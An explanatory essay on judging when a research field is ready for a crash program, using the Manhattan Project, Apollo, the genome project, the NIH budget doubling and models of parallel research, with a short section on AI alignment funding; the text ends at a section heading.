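# Judging when a research field is ready for a crash program

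## What is a crash program, and what does it mean for a field to be ready for one?

A crash program is a centrally directed effort that spends far more than a field's normal budget to reach a set goal sooner. The usual examples are the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and the Apollo program, which landed Americans on the Moon in 1969. People who want faster progress on other problems often ask for a Manhattan Project of their own. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020), a paper on when a government might try to build human-level artificial intelligence (AI) through a crash program, uses a thought experiment to show the method's limits. If the US government had spent 4% of national income, or even 40%, on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no working bomb by 1935, because nobody in 1932 knew what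 to spend the money on.

James Chadwick discovered the neutron only in 1932, and physicists did not learn until the end of 1938 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. The wartime project could assign separate jobs, such as enriching uranium, working out the metallurgy of unfamiliar metals and designing the explosive lenses that squeeze a bomb's core evenly. Nobody could have listed such jobs in 1932. More funding can make a discovery more likely, but it doesn't let planners schedule one. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and split it without noticing, so a much larger community of physicists might have found fission some years early. But a planner in 1932 had no reason to single out uranium, and a three-year program would have had to both discover fission and build the factories.

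### Bottlenecks, roadmaps and surface area

Nuclear weapons research in 1932 faced a conceptual bottleneck, in which progress depends on an idea, theory or definition that nobody yet has. Levin and Maas give AI before 1950 as an extreme case. They argue that until Alan Turing published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" that year, nobody had even formulated the problem, and resources hardly mattered.

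In an engineering bottleneck, researchers have the main ideas, and progress depends on building, testing, scaling and staffing. Rocketry was in this state in 1961. In *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States*, von Braun (1961) judged that a Moon landing needed a tenfold jump in performance over existing rockets, and that "with an all-out crash program" the United States could manage it in 1967 or 1968. The jump required bigger engines and a great deal of testing, but no new physics. *Crash program*, an encyclopedia article, traces the term to a similar situation in wartime, when radar sets had been designed but the armed forces needed them months before any factory could start mass production, and so ordered hand-built ones.

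Real projects contain some of both. Even a well-understood engineering effort raises theoretical puzzles, and Levin and Maas suggest treating a puzzle as part of the engineering if one could confidently expect a large number of well-paid scientists to solve it eventually. A conceptual bottleneck is a puzzle that one couldn't confidently expect them to solve.

A roadmap is an ordered list of sub-problems whose solutions would together achieve the goal. The wartime bomb project had one, with jobs ranging from enrichment to explosive lenses. A roadmap matters because it tends to enlarge a problem's surface area, meaning how far people can divide the problem into parts and work on them at once. Levin and Maas take the term "surface area" from Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher. Sequencing a genome has a large surface area, since one laboratory can read one chromosome while another laboratory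 reads the next. Pregnancy has almost none, because nine women cannot produce a baby in one month. A roadmap does not guarantee a large surface area, since each step may have to wait for the one before.

A field is ready for a crash program when such a program would bring its goal much closer. Levin and Maas call this a "runway" and suggest that the program should shorten a path of more than a decade to roughly the three and a half years of the Manhattan Project, or at most the eight years of Apollo. They also list six rough signals that a field is nearing readiness, including well-stated sub-problems and the behavior of well-informed laboratories and governments.

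A field may never become ready for a crash program. Its problem might depend on a single missing insight that costs almost nothing to apply once found. The problem would then go from unsolved to nearly solved, with no point at which a huge budget would have helped. Levin and Maas think this unlikely for human-level AI because the comparable precedents (the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, the human genome, and the big physics instruments) all needed large-scale engineering. These precedents are weaker evidence than they seem, because Levin and Maas drew them from a list of megaprojects, which would leave out any problem solved by one cheap idea.

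### Ready for what, at what price, and by when

Whether a field is ready for a crash program depends on the program's goal, budget and deadline, so a claim that a field is "ready" is incomplete unless it specifies all three.

NASA's advice to Vice President Lyndon Johnson in the spring of 1961 shows all three at work. Hugh Dryden, in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, gave 1967 as a possible date for the earliest attempt at a crewed landing, "with an accelerated U.S. effort". According to *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, a history of the agency, the estimate that reached Johnson for a landing in that year was about $33 billion, which was $10 billion more than NASA's whole projected budget for the next ten years. So a landing in 1967 was within reach at one price and out of reach at the price the government had been planning to pay. For a humbler goal the answer was different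 again. Dryden thought that the existing program, with no acceleration, might bring back a sample of the Moon's surface in 1964. (It did not. The first American samples came home with Apollo 11 in 1969, a reminder that these judgments are forecasts.)

The first cost estimate is often wrong too. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the original estimate for the bomb at roughly $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By 1946 the project had cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much. Nuclear physics in 1942 was ready for a crash program at the higher cost. If officials had held the project to the original estimate, they would almost certainly have had no bomb in 1945 and might have concluded that the science was immature.

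Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, modeled research in which a manager can name many possible approaches, each with a small chance of working. Under a range of assumptions, the manager can shorten the expected time to success, but each additional month saved adds more to the expected cost than the last. The model starts from a list of approaches worth trying, which a planner in 1932 did not have.

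A field can also be ready in one part and not in another. The Human Genome Project set out to read the full sequence of human DNA. According to *Human Genome Project*, a fact sheet from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the 2003 sequence covered a little over 90% of the genome, as close to complete as the technology of the time allowed. The rest consisted largely of long repetitive stretches that the machines could not put in order. Researchers filled in most of it in 2022 and 2023, using methods that read much longer pieces of DNA. More money in 2003 would have bought more of the same machines, which could not have sequenced those stretches. The project still rightly counts as a success, because most of what biologists wanted was in the part the field was ready to sequence.

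### How large the past efforts were

Spending in different decades is hard to compare directly, so the usual measure is a program's share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The Congressional Research Service gives this share for the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the energy research that followed the oil crises of the 1970s. The Department of Energy's *Budget* lists US funding for the Human Genome Project by year, and dividing the 2003 figure by that year's GDP of roughly $11.5 trillion gives its share. CERN puts its own construction costs for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, at 6,510 million Swiss francs including staff, or around 500 million a year over the building period.

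| Program | Period | Yearly cost | Share of GDP in peak year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | $4 billion on average (2008 dollars) | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 1960–1973 | $7 billion on average (2008 dollars) | 0.4% |
| US energy research at its height | 1975–1980 | $7 billion on average (2008 dollars) | 0.1% |
| Human Genome Project, US funding | 1990–2003 | from $87 million to $437 million (dollars of each year) | about 0.004% |
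| Large Hadron Collider, construction | 1996–2008 | about 500 million Swiss francs | cost shared among many countries |

By this measure, the Manhattan Project and Apollo were each about a hundred times the size of the genome project at its height. The figures are rough, but neither of the following corrections is nearly large enough to close that gap. In *A new accounting for Apollo*, Dreier reconstructed the program's cost from budget records and got $25.8 billion including facilities and tracking stations, compared with the $19.4 billion that the Congressional Research Service took from NASA. The familiar "$3 billion" for the genome project is too high, because it covers a wide range of genetics research, of which sequencing human DNA was a small fraction.

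The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, 0.4%, would be about $130 billion in 2026, based on the $32.5 trillion US GDP projected in the White House's *Analytical Perspectives Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Private companies now invest more than that, although Levin and Maas, who calculated $80 billion for the smaller economy of 2020, thought an effort on that scale effectively beyond their means. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet passed $400 billion in 2025 and should exceed $800 billion in 2026, about six times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Not all of that is for AI, but a different measure gives a similar result. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, finds that US business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-center buildings reached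 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from a norm of 1.3% between 2009 and 2024. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is itself three times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

### Money, direction and urgency

The AI industry is not necessarily running a crash program. The Manhattan Project combined large budgets, central direction and urgency, and people who call for a new one tend to treat these as a single thing, but they can easily occur separately.

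The AI companies have money and, as rivals, are in a hurry, but nobody directs them as a group or sets them a common goal. The Large Hadron Collider had a definite goal and one organization in charge, but little urgency. The decision to build it came in December 1994, and protons first circulated in September 2008 (CERN, *The Large Hadron Collider*). Artemis, NASA's current program to return people to the Moon, has the same goal and agency as Apollo but far less money. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts Artemis spending from 2017 to a first landing planned for 2028 at roughly $105 billion, compared with $290 billion for Apollo up to its first landing, both in present-day money. Artemis isn't missing any ideas, since people have already walked on the Moon, so it shows that a field can be entirely ready and still move slowly without the money to go faster.

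American energy research in the late 1970s is the most instructive of these cases. Observers generally rate it less successful than the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and its budget is not the obvious reason, since its yearly average matched Apollo's. It also had the support of President Jimmy Carter, who called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war". But it lacked a single goal. The Congressional Research Service counts at least three, which sometimes conflicted: diverse sources of energy, commercially viable technologies, and protection of the environment. New energy technology also had to win over private buyers, whereas the government itself wanted the bomb and the Moon rocket and could accept them at almost any price. When oil prices fell in the 1980s, private buyers lost much of their reason to buy the new technology.

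### Starting too early and starting too late

A government makes a premature start when it launches a crash program before the field is ready. Levin and Maas count the Strategic Computing Initiative as one. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year on it from 1983 to 1993 in pursuit of machine intelligence. The obvious cost of a premature program is wasted money, but it can also pull scientists away from the basic questions that are holding the field back and commit them to whichever approach looked best when the funding arrived. Its failure can also make sponsors wary of the field later, when it may have become ready.

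The opposite error, a missed start, is the failure to launch a crash program in a field that was ready. A vaccine or a weapon then arrives years later than it could have, and in a contest a rival may get there first. Missed starts leave historians very little to study, with no abandoned laboratory and no audit, so premature starts probably look more common in the record, relative to missed ones, than they are.

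An official who avoids starting too early by insisting on a complete roadmap will often start too late. Suppose a program costs *C*, brings a benefit worth *B* if the field is ready, and brings nothing if it is not. Starting is then worthwhile whenever the probability of readiness is greater than *C*/*B*. If success would be worth twenty times the cost, a chance slightly better than one in twenty is enough. This calculation overstates the case for starting, because it ignores the harm a failed program can do to its field and the option of waiting a year to learn more. Still, it explains how a sensible government might launch a program that it expects to fail. Rivalry also encourages early starts. Levin and Maas expect that a state which believes human-level AI is within reach of a crash program will assume its rivals can see this too, and will start at once, even if it is unsure of the science.

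### Why the question arises for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. Developers can already train a model to follow instructions most of the time. They cannot yet show that it will keep doing so in situations unlike its training, or when its work is too difficult for people to check. Supporters of a crash program argue that alignment researchers face a deadline they do not control. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the means to build more capable systems, and if systems far beyond human ability arrive before anyone knows how to align them, the damage could be irreversible. Anyone who accepts that argument will worry far more about starting too late than about wasting money. Skeptics reply that alignment may be where nuclear physics was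 in 1932. Researchers still disagree about what a solution would consist of, and spending $130 billion a year would not by itself settle the disagreement.

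## When does more money buy time in research?

Extra money shortens a research task mainly by letting more people work on it at once, so the saving depends on the task's surface area. A simple formula shows how much. If one team would need *S* years for the serial part of a task, which has to happen in order, and *P* years for the parallel part, which separate teams can share, then

time with *n* teams = *S* + *P*/*n*.

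The table applies this formula to two imaginary tasks that would each take one team ten years. The figures are made up for illustration.

| Teams | Years, if 2 are serial and 8 parallel | Years, if 8 are serial and 2 parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 2.08 | 8.02 |

Ten teams save more than seven years on the mostly parallel task and less than two on the mostly serial one. Going from ten teams to a hundred saves less than another year on either, and no number of teams can bring the time below *S*. Speed also costs far more when the work is mostly serial. If a sponsor pays all ten teams throughout, the mostly parallel task uses 28 team-years of salary instead of ten, and the mostly serial task uses 82. A conceptual bottleneck tends to raise costs in the same way as mostly serial work, since most of the staff have little useful to do until somebody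 has the idea.

The formula overstates how much time extra teams save, because it assumes that dividing the work takes no time. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Ten teams form 45 pairs, and a hundred teams form 4,950. If each pair added one day to the project, the mostly parallel task would take 2.9 years with ten teams but more than fifteen years with a hundred, longer than one team would need alone. Brooks admitted that this claim was an outrageous oversimplification. It fits late projects with tightly connected parts much better than it fits research groups that rarely need to talk to each other.

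### Rival attempts at one problem

Teams can also each attack the whole problem in a different way, instead of dividing it. Scherer gives the example of ten approaches, each with a 20% chance of success. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A manager who runs all ten at once finishes in one period and pays for ten attempts. A manager who runs them one at a time, stopping at the first success, has the same 89% chance, but on average needs four or five periods and pays for four or five attempts. The extra money in the first case goes on attempts that may turn out to be unnecessary.

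The extra cost of running attempts at the same time depends on how sure the manager wants to be of success. In Scherer's calculations, a plan with a 99% chance of success cost about 4.3 times as much when the manager ran all the attempts at once as when the same attempts were spaced over 25 periods. For a plan with a 50% chance, the ratio was only 1.4.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 60% chance that all ten approaches lack the same missing idea and will fail, and that otherwise each has a 20% chance of success as before. The 60% is also only an illustration, since nobody could measure it. The probability that at least one of the ten attempts succeeds is now 0.4 × 0.89, or about 36%. Adding more attempts could never raise it above 40%, whereas supplying the missing idea would raise it to 89%. The sponsor would still learn something from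 ten failures, which would raise the probability that an idea is missing from 60% to about 93%.

Central direction makes such a shared failure more likely. Scherer observed that when one organization runs several approaches at once, they tend "to hew to a fairly narrow conceptual line" that its leaders favor. His example is the US Air Force's early preference for heat sinks, masses of metal that absorb the heat of a warhead's re-entry. A crash program may therefore be paying for fewer independent attempts than it has contractors.

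Economists at RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force, studied when rival attempts at the same goal are worth paying for. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, found the argument for them clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The atomic bomb project, which pursued rival routes to fissile material, is the famous example.

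Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, re-examines a worked example from Nelson's 1961 article in which the Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The design has a 40% chance of proving good, in which case finishing it costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it costs $100 million and takes 50 months.

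| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two prototypes at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three prototypes at once | $91 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building two prototypes is both faster and cheaper than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from finishing a bad design. A third prototype saves another four months and costs about $3 million, which is worth paying if each month of delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumed. But even a hundred prototypes could not bring the total below 40 months, the serial part of the project, because engineers must test a prototype before they can develop it.

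Scherer objected that Nelson had ignored the option in the last row, which is to build a second prototype only if the first disappoints. This is the cheapest strategy and the slowest, so including it restores the trade-off between time and money. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, disputed that trade-off, insisting to skeptical economists in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the least expensive. Scherer and his co-author Merton Peck agreed with him about very slow projects, which keep paying overheads year after year, but not about projects already moving quickly.

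A mixture of the two strategies often does best. In another of Scherer's examples, each trial has a 1% chance of success. The most profitable single round has 108 trials and a 66% chance of finding an answer. With two rounds, the manager can plan for up to 174 trials, because an early success would cancel the second round. The chance of success rises to 83%, while the expected time rises only from 1.00 to 1.42 years. Two rounds also let researchers learn from the failures in the first round before starting the second, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

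### Whether large teams find fewer new ideas

A sponsor with plenty of money must also decide how large to make the research teams. Wu, Wang and Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (*Nature*, 2019) and concluded that small teams tend to introduce new ideas, while large teams tend to develop existing ones. If so, a crash program built from large teams would suit an engineering bottleneck but might do little for a conceptual one.

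Their measure of disruption uses citations. Let *F* be the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *R* the number that cite only the references. The disruption index is

*D* = (*F* − *B*)/(*F* + *B* + *R*).

The disruption score runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later researchers cite the paper but not the work it drew on, which suggests that it opened a new line of research. An earlier version of the study, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, found that solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but their papers were 72% more likely to be among the 5% most disruptive. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared papers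 that the same scientist wrote in teams of different sizes and controlled for the papers' content.

Huang and Xie (2026) dispute this finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, arguing that it is largely an artifact of long reference lists. Larger teams cite more papers, which makes it more likely that a later author will also cite one of them, and this lowers *D* regardless of the paper's content. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors, the trend reversed. They also built a new index that scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results. On this index, disruption rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index also separates Nobel Prize papers and other recognized breakthroughs from ordinary papers much better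 than *D* does.

Lingfei Wu, the lead author of the original study, replied the same month with two colleagues in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). Their example is a 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that forms in some gases at extremely low temperatures. The paper reported condensation in sodium just after another group had achieved it in rubidium. It won a Nobel Prize, but it plainly extended earlier work. It scores −0.55 on *D* and +0.61 on the new index. The new index averages over a paper's references, so an obscure reference counts as much as a famous one. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself can never produce a negative score. Of 107 Nobel papers that *D* classes as developing earlier work, the new index classes 106 as disruptive.

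That is a serious objection. Huang and Xie's index seems to be good at picking out important papers but poor at telling new ideas from brilliant development of existing ones, so it can't establish that large teams are better at producing ideas. But the reply only partly supports the original claim. Lin and colleagues compared papers with equally long reference lists and showed that larger teams write more of the most developmental papers, but not that small teams write more of the most disruptive ones, which is what matters for a conceptual bottleneck. None of these studies shows what would happen if a funder changed the size of a team.

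Team size on a paper is also different from the size of a program, since a program with ten thousand researchers could organize them in two thousand groups of five. James Evans, one of the original authors, recommended something close to this in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, urging funders to back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts". The arithmetic of independent attempts supports that advice whichever index is right. But funding small groups may not be enough. In the 2017 version of the study, small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that cautious reviewers, or the need to stick to a funded plan, could be responsible. The result uses the disputed index, so it is only tentative.

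### How fast a field can absorb money

Even work that can be split among many people needs people who can do it. A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of new money it can turn into useful work within a given time. The best-studied test came when the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, doubled from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Few scientists had expected such a large and rapid increase, according to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, a study of its effect on young researchers.

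*What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) traced where the money went. Some of it went to higher prices, since spending rose by 76% after general inflation but only 66% after allowing for the faster-rising costs of biomedical research. Much of it went to bigger grants. Between 1997 and 2003, the average new research grant of the standard type grew by 59%, from about $217,000 to $345,000, while the yearly number of such grants, new and renewed, grew by only about 21%. The number of funded projects therefore grew far more slowly than the budget, though this isn't evidence of waste, because a bigger grant can pay for more research.

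The number of laboratory heads barely changed during the doubling. The number of postdocs, researchers in temporary jobs after their doctorates, rose quickly. American universities could not train new PhDs in time, so many of the new postdocs came from abroad, as *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, a study of the biomedical job market, explains. A field without a pool of foreign or neighboring talent would have had to wait for its own students to graduate. Training then becomes part of the serial time, and offering more money in the meantime mostly raises the salaries of the experts who already exist. (AI systems that could do the research themselves would loosen this limit.)

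The doubling's effect on science is harder to judge. Freeman and Van Reenen report that Frederick Sachs, writing in *The Scientist*, counted biomedical papers from American laboratories and found steady growth after 1999, with no jump corresponding to the extra money. McNally (2012), in *Advocacy*, a speech to medical researchers, claims instead that the money effectively doubled scientific output. McNally's evidence is the yearly number of papers that the medical database PubMed returns for "cancer" and "cardiovascular". This is weak support because PubMed covers papers from all over the world, and other countries were expanding their research too. Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that output rose, but they add that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and that a count of papers can miss an improvement in quality.

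The aftermath is much clearer. Budget growth fell to 3% in 2004 and to zero by 2007, just as the enlarged workforce was applying for grants. The success rate of applications fell from 35% in 2003 to under 24% in 2006 among researchers who had held NIH grants before, and from about 21% to 15% among first-time applicants. Scientists responded by submitting more proposals, which took time away from research and overloaded the reviewers.

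Freeman and Van Reenen conclude that the government should have raised spending gradually. They argue that disruption grows faster than the rate of expansion, so opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. This is good advice for a funder who wants the most research per dollar over several decades, but it applies less to a crash program, whose sponsor has already decided to pay extra for speed. The NIH doubling was not a crash program, because it had no single goal and scientists proposed their own projects. It is still a discouraging precedent, because budget growth of about 15% a year caused obvious strain in a large, mature field, and people who ask for a Manhattan Project usually want a small field to grow many times over.

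### Whether money can buy ideas

Money can pay for more people to look for an idea, better instruments and faster experiments, and each of these sometimes shortens the serial part of a task. Skeptics of crash programs often say that ideas cannot be bought. They are right that money cannot buy a particular idea by a particular date, but the general claim is too strong.

Some discoveries that look like flashes of insight come from searching through a long list of candidates. Scherer cites Thomas Edison, who is said to have tested 1,600 materials for the filament of the electric lamp, and DuPont, which made 81 related compounds in 1934 in the work that led to nylon. More laboratories could have gone through either list sooner, because the researchers already knew what they wanted the material to do and how to test it.

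More people can also speed up a discovery that no one can foresee, if the facts it depends on are already available. Suppose one group would take eight years on average to find an idea, with the same chance of success each year. The first of ten equally able, independent groups to find it would take less than ten months on average. More groups can therefore remove most of a wait that, to someone watching only one group, looks like a series of steps that must be done in order. Fission, which Fermi's group missed in 1934, may have been a discovery of this kind. Before the neutron was discovered in 1932, though, ten groups would have had little advantage over one.

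Faster experiments can shorten serial work, which extra teams cannot do. Suppose the eight serial years in the earlier example are sixteen six-month experiments, and each can be designed only after the last has finished. A hundred teams would still need just over eight years, but ten teams with equipment that halves the length of each experiment would need 4.2 years. A new instrument can also let researchers see something they could not see before, as machines that read longer pieces of DNA did for the human genome. But someone has to invent and build the instrument first, which adds a serial step unless a prototype already exists. Some experiments also have a natural length. Doctors who want to know whether a cancer treatment keeps patients alive for five years have to wait five years, unless they can find an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival.

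Paying more people to search also doesn't ensure that they will search in different places. Freeman and Van Reenen suspected that competition for grants after the NIH budget doubled pushed scientists away from big questions and toward manageable, fashionable ones that reviewers would approve. When this happens, a sponsor can fund hundreds of groups and effectively get only a handful of independent searches.

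## Which signs of readiness have been proposed?

An official considering a crash program has to judge a field's surface area from outward signs, because it cannot be measured directly. Scientists, economists and engineers have proposed such signs since at least the early 1960s, though mostly for other decisions, such as how to divide a science budget or which social problems to assign to researchers. Only the most recent of the main proposals is about crash programs.

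### Ripe fields and worthwhile fields

US government spending on research and development rose from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962. Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a center of nuclear research in Tennessee, expected society to limit this growth sooner or later. In *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963), he suggested how to choose between fields when it did. His internal criteria are whether a field is "ready for exploitation" and whether its scientists are competent. His external criteria are reasons the work might be worth doing: a useful technology depends on it, it helps neighboring sciences, or it serves social goals such as health and defense. In a sequel the following year, he called a good rating on the internal criteria necessary for large-scale public support, but not sufficient.

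Weinberg did not explain how to recognize a field that is ready. He thought only experts who knew a field intimately could judge whether it was ready, but he did not trust them to decide how much support it deserved. In a panel of specialists, "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same", so he wanted every panel to include scientists from neighboring fields. He also knew that judgments of readiness could be badly wrong. In 1952 the United States began a large effort to control nuclear fusion because people thought success was much closer than it turned out to be.

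The five fields that Weinberg rated give a better idea of what he meant by readiness. Molecular biology was the ripest, with a major success almost every month. Money no longer limited its growth, so he wanted to pay for more students. High-energy physics, which studies particles smaller than the atomic nucleus, also knew what to do next, but he thought it contributed too little to other sciences and to human welfare to justify its cost. He considered nuclear energy very ripe, and predicted that a tenth of the effort going into human spaceflight could produce, within ten or fifteen years, reactors able to draw on an almost unlimited supply of uranium and thorium. He admitted to being biased about this. (Reactors of that kind still supply only a tiny share of the world's electricity.)

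Six years before the first Moon landing, Weinberg was unsure about human spaceflight because the rockets were in good shape but nobody yet knew how well people would tolerate radiation and weightlessness. He thought the behavioral sciences had able researchers and important questions but lacked "deeply fruitful, and generally accepted, points of departure", which is a good description of a conceptual bottleneck. He was glad that the government was spending very little on these sciences.

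Victor Weisskopf, the head of CERN, replied to Weinberg's low rating of high-energy physics, and *Physics Today* published his letter with Weinberg's answer in June 1964 as *Two Open Letters*. Weisskopf accepted the external criteria but argued that Weinberg had applied them superficially. Protons and neutrons are the basis of all matter, he wrote, so a science that explains their structure could hardly be remote from the others. He also thought that subnuclear particles probably played a role in the enormous release of energy at the centers of some galaxies. (Astronomers now attribute it to matter falling into giant black holes.) Weinberg answered that few other sciences were waiting for results from high-energy physics. In 1926, by contrast, the lack of a theory of the atom "was holding up progress in all of physical science", until quantum mechanics supplied one.

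The two men disagreed about what the results of high-energy physics would be worth, but neither doubted that the field was ready for more money. Worth and readiness are separate questions, and people who call for a crash program often answer only the first. A cure for a terrible disease would be worth a great deal even if nobody knows how to look for it.

Later advisers tended to overlook readiness. Allan Bromley, later science adviser to the first President Bush, chaired a survey of American physics, published in 1972, with Weinberg on the committee. The survey replaced Weinberg's criteria with three classes of its own, one of which covered the available scientists, instruments and institutions. In *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?*, Bromley (2003) reviewed four decades of attempts to rank scientific fields and proposed six questions, each scored from 1 to 10.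 They cover a field's potential to bring new understanding, help other sciences, lead to new technology and meet national needs, its use of existing facilities, and its closeness to the international frontier. None covers whether researchers know how to attack the problem. Because Bromley adds the scores, high scores on some questions can offset a low score on another, so an important but hopeless problem could still rank near the top even if a seventh question covered readiness.

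Bromley adds one useful point, that scientific fields increasingly depend on each other. He cites Harold Varmus, a former director of the NIH, who observed that breakthroughs in chemistry, physics and engineering had driven much of the recent progress in the health sciences. A field can become ready because of work its own experts are not following, which is another reason to put outsiders on the panel.

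### Whether the theory has to be finished first

In the 1970s Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn, known as the Starnberg group after the Bavarian town where they worked, linked a field's readiness to the maturity of its theory. They asked when society can steer a science toward goals that society chooses, a process they called finalization. In their account, a young field has no theory strong enough to organize it, and researchers explore all sorts of problems, including practical ones. Examples are chemistry before Lavoisier and, more recently, cancer research. Once a strong theory appears, it largely determines which problems matter and in what order to tackle them, which leaves little room for outside goals. When the theory is mature, it constrains the choice of problems less, and sponsors can influence the direction in which researchers extend it.

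The publisher's description of *Finalization in Science* (2011), a collection of essays on the thesis, calls such mature theories "closed". Scientists can no longer improve them by small changes, only by replacing the whole structure. Applied to crash programs, the thesis would imply that a government should wait until the relevant theory is closed. Böhme, van den Daele and Krohn made the weaker claim that theoretical maturity was one of three causes of the opening of science to outside goals, with physics and chemistry as the examples. The second cause, seen in psychology, was partly giving up the demand for causal explanations. The third was the need to combine ecological approaches with the traditional analytical ones.

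The thesis set off a bitter debate in Germany from 1976 to 1982. Much of the debate was political, since the group was suggesting that scientists in mature fields could legitimately lose some of their freedom to choose their own questions. Critics also raised a philosophical objection that matters more here, arguing that the group had never shown any theory to be complete in an interesting sense. If a complete theory is one that will never need revising, nobody can know in advance that a theory is complete. If it is one that works well enough for the purpose at hand, the thesis is nearly circular, because working well enough is what makes a field ready. Either way, an official could not use completeness as a test.

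### A working core and a clear test

Vaccines also count against waiting for a complete theory, because doctors used one long before anyone could explain how it worked. Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, and Richard Nelson, the economist who had studied rival prototypes for the Air Force, made vaccines their main example in a December 2008 article in *Nature*. Nelson had long wondered why a country that could put people on the Moon could not do more for the poor in its cities. The article offers three rules for telling which social problems technology can fix. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, treats them as an answer to Weinberg's challenge to identify when technology can get around a social problem.

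The first rule in *Three rules for technological fixes*, as Hill words it, is that the technology "must largely embody the cause–effect relationship connecting problem to solution". A vaccine prevents disease largely by itself, so it succeeds even in a badly run health system. The second rule is that people must be able to judge the technology's effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. When they can, doctors, parents, schools, insurers, manufacturers and regulators can coordinate their efforts. The third is that research is most likely to make a decisive difference when it improves an existing standardized technical core. For vaccination that core is the vaccine itself, which came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom and which researchers have improved for two centuries.

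The teaching of reading is a contrasting case. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, a summary from Sarewitz's university, Sarewitz and Nelson found that no method or theory had achieved lasting or widespread dominance, and that there was no compelling evidence of improvement even over a century. Teachers have no equivalent of the vaccine, and what works varies with the setting. Sarewitz and Nelson want sponsors of research on such problems to describe it honestly as basic research, with success possible only in the long term and a significant chance of failure, but they do not conclude that governments should stop funding it.

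The rules need some adjustment for crash programs. Sarewitz and Nelson were thinking of solutions that millions of people have to use, where it matters a great deal that the technology works even for untrained or careless users. This matters less when the government is the only customer and can train a few specialists, as with the atomic bomb and the Moon rocket.

*A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* (Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, 2016) points out that the rules are neither sufficient nor necessary for progress. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery without a supporting body of theory or a standard device to improve. The paper recommends using the rules to screen out unpromising technologies. Experts would rate each technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a formula would combine the ratings so that a zero on any rule gives a zero overall.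 One simple way to do this is to multiply the three ratings. A technology rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.63, but the product is only 0.08. Multiplying therefore keeps strengths from hiding a fatal weakness, as they do in Bromley's sum.

Such a formula can be a sensible way to spend a large budget, even though its rules are not necessary for success and it would have rejected lucky accidents like Volta's battery. A sponsor has to decide beforehand, and nobody before Volta had good grounds for betting on that discovery.

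In practice, careful people can apply the rules and reach different answers. Hill reports that Sarewitz and Nelson applied them to climate change and concluded that research should concentrate on removing carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-carbon energy. Solar power has since become cheap and spread around the world, while air capture remains expensive and tiny in scale. Solar panels arguably satisfied all three rules in 2008. They turn sunlight into electricity with little help from the user, anyone can measure the output, and the silicon cell was already a standard product.

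### Why NASA's scale rates a device and not a field

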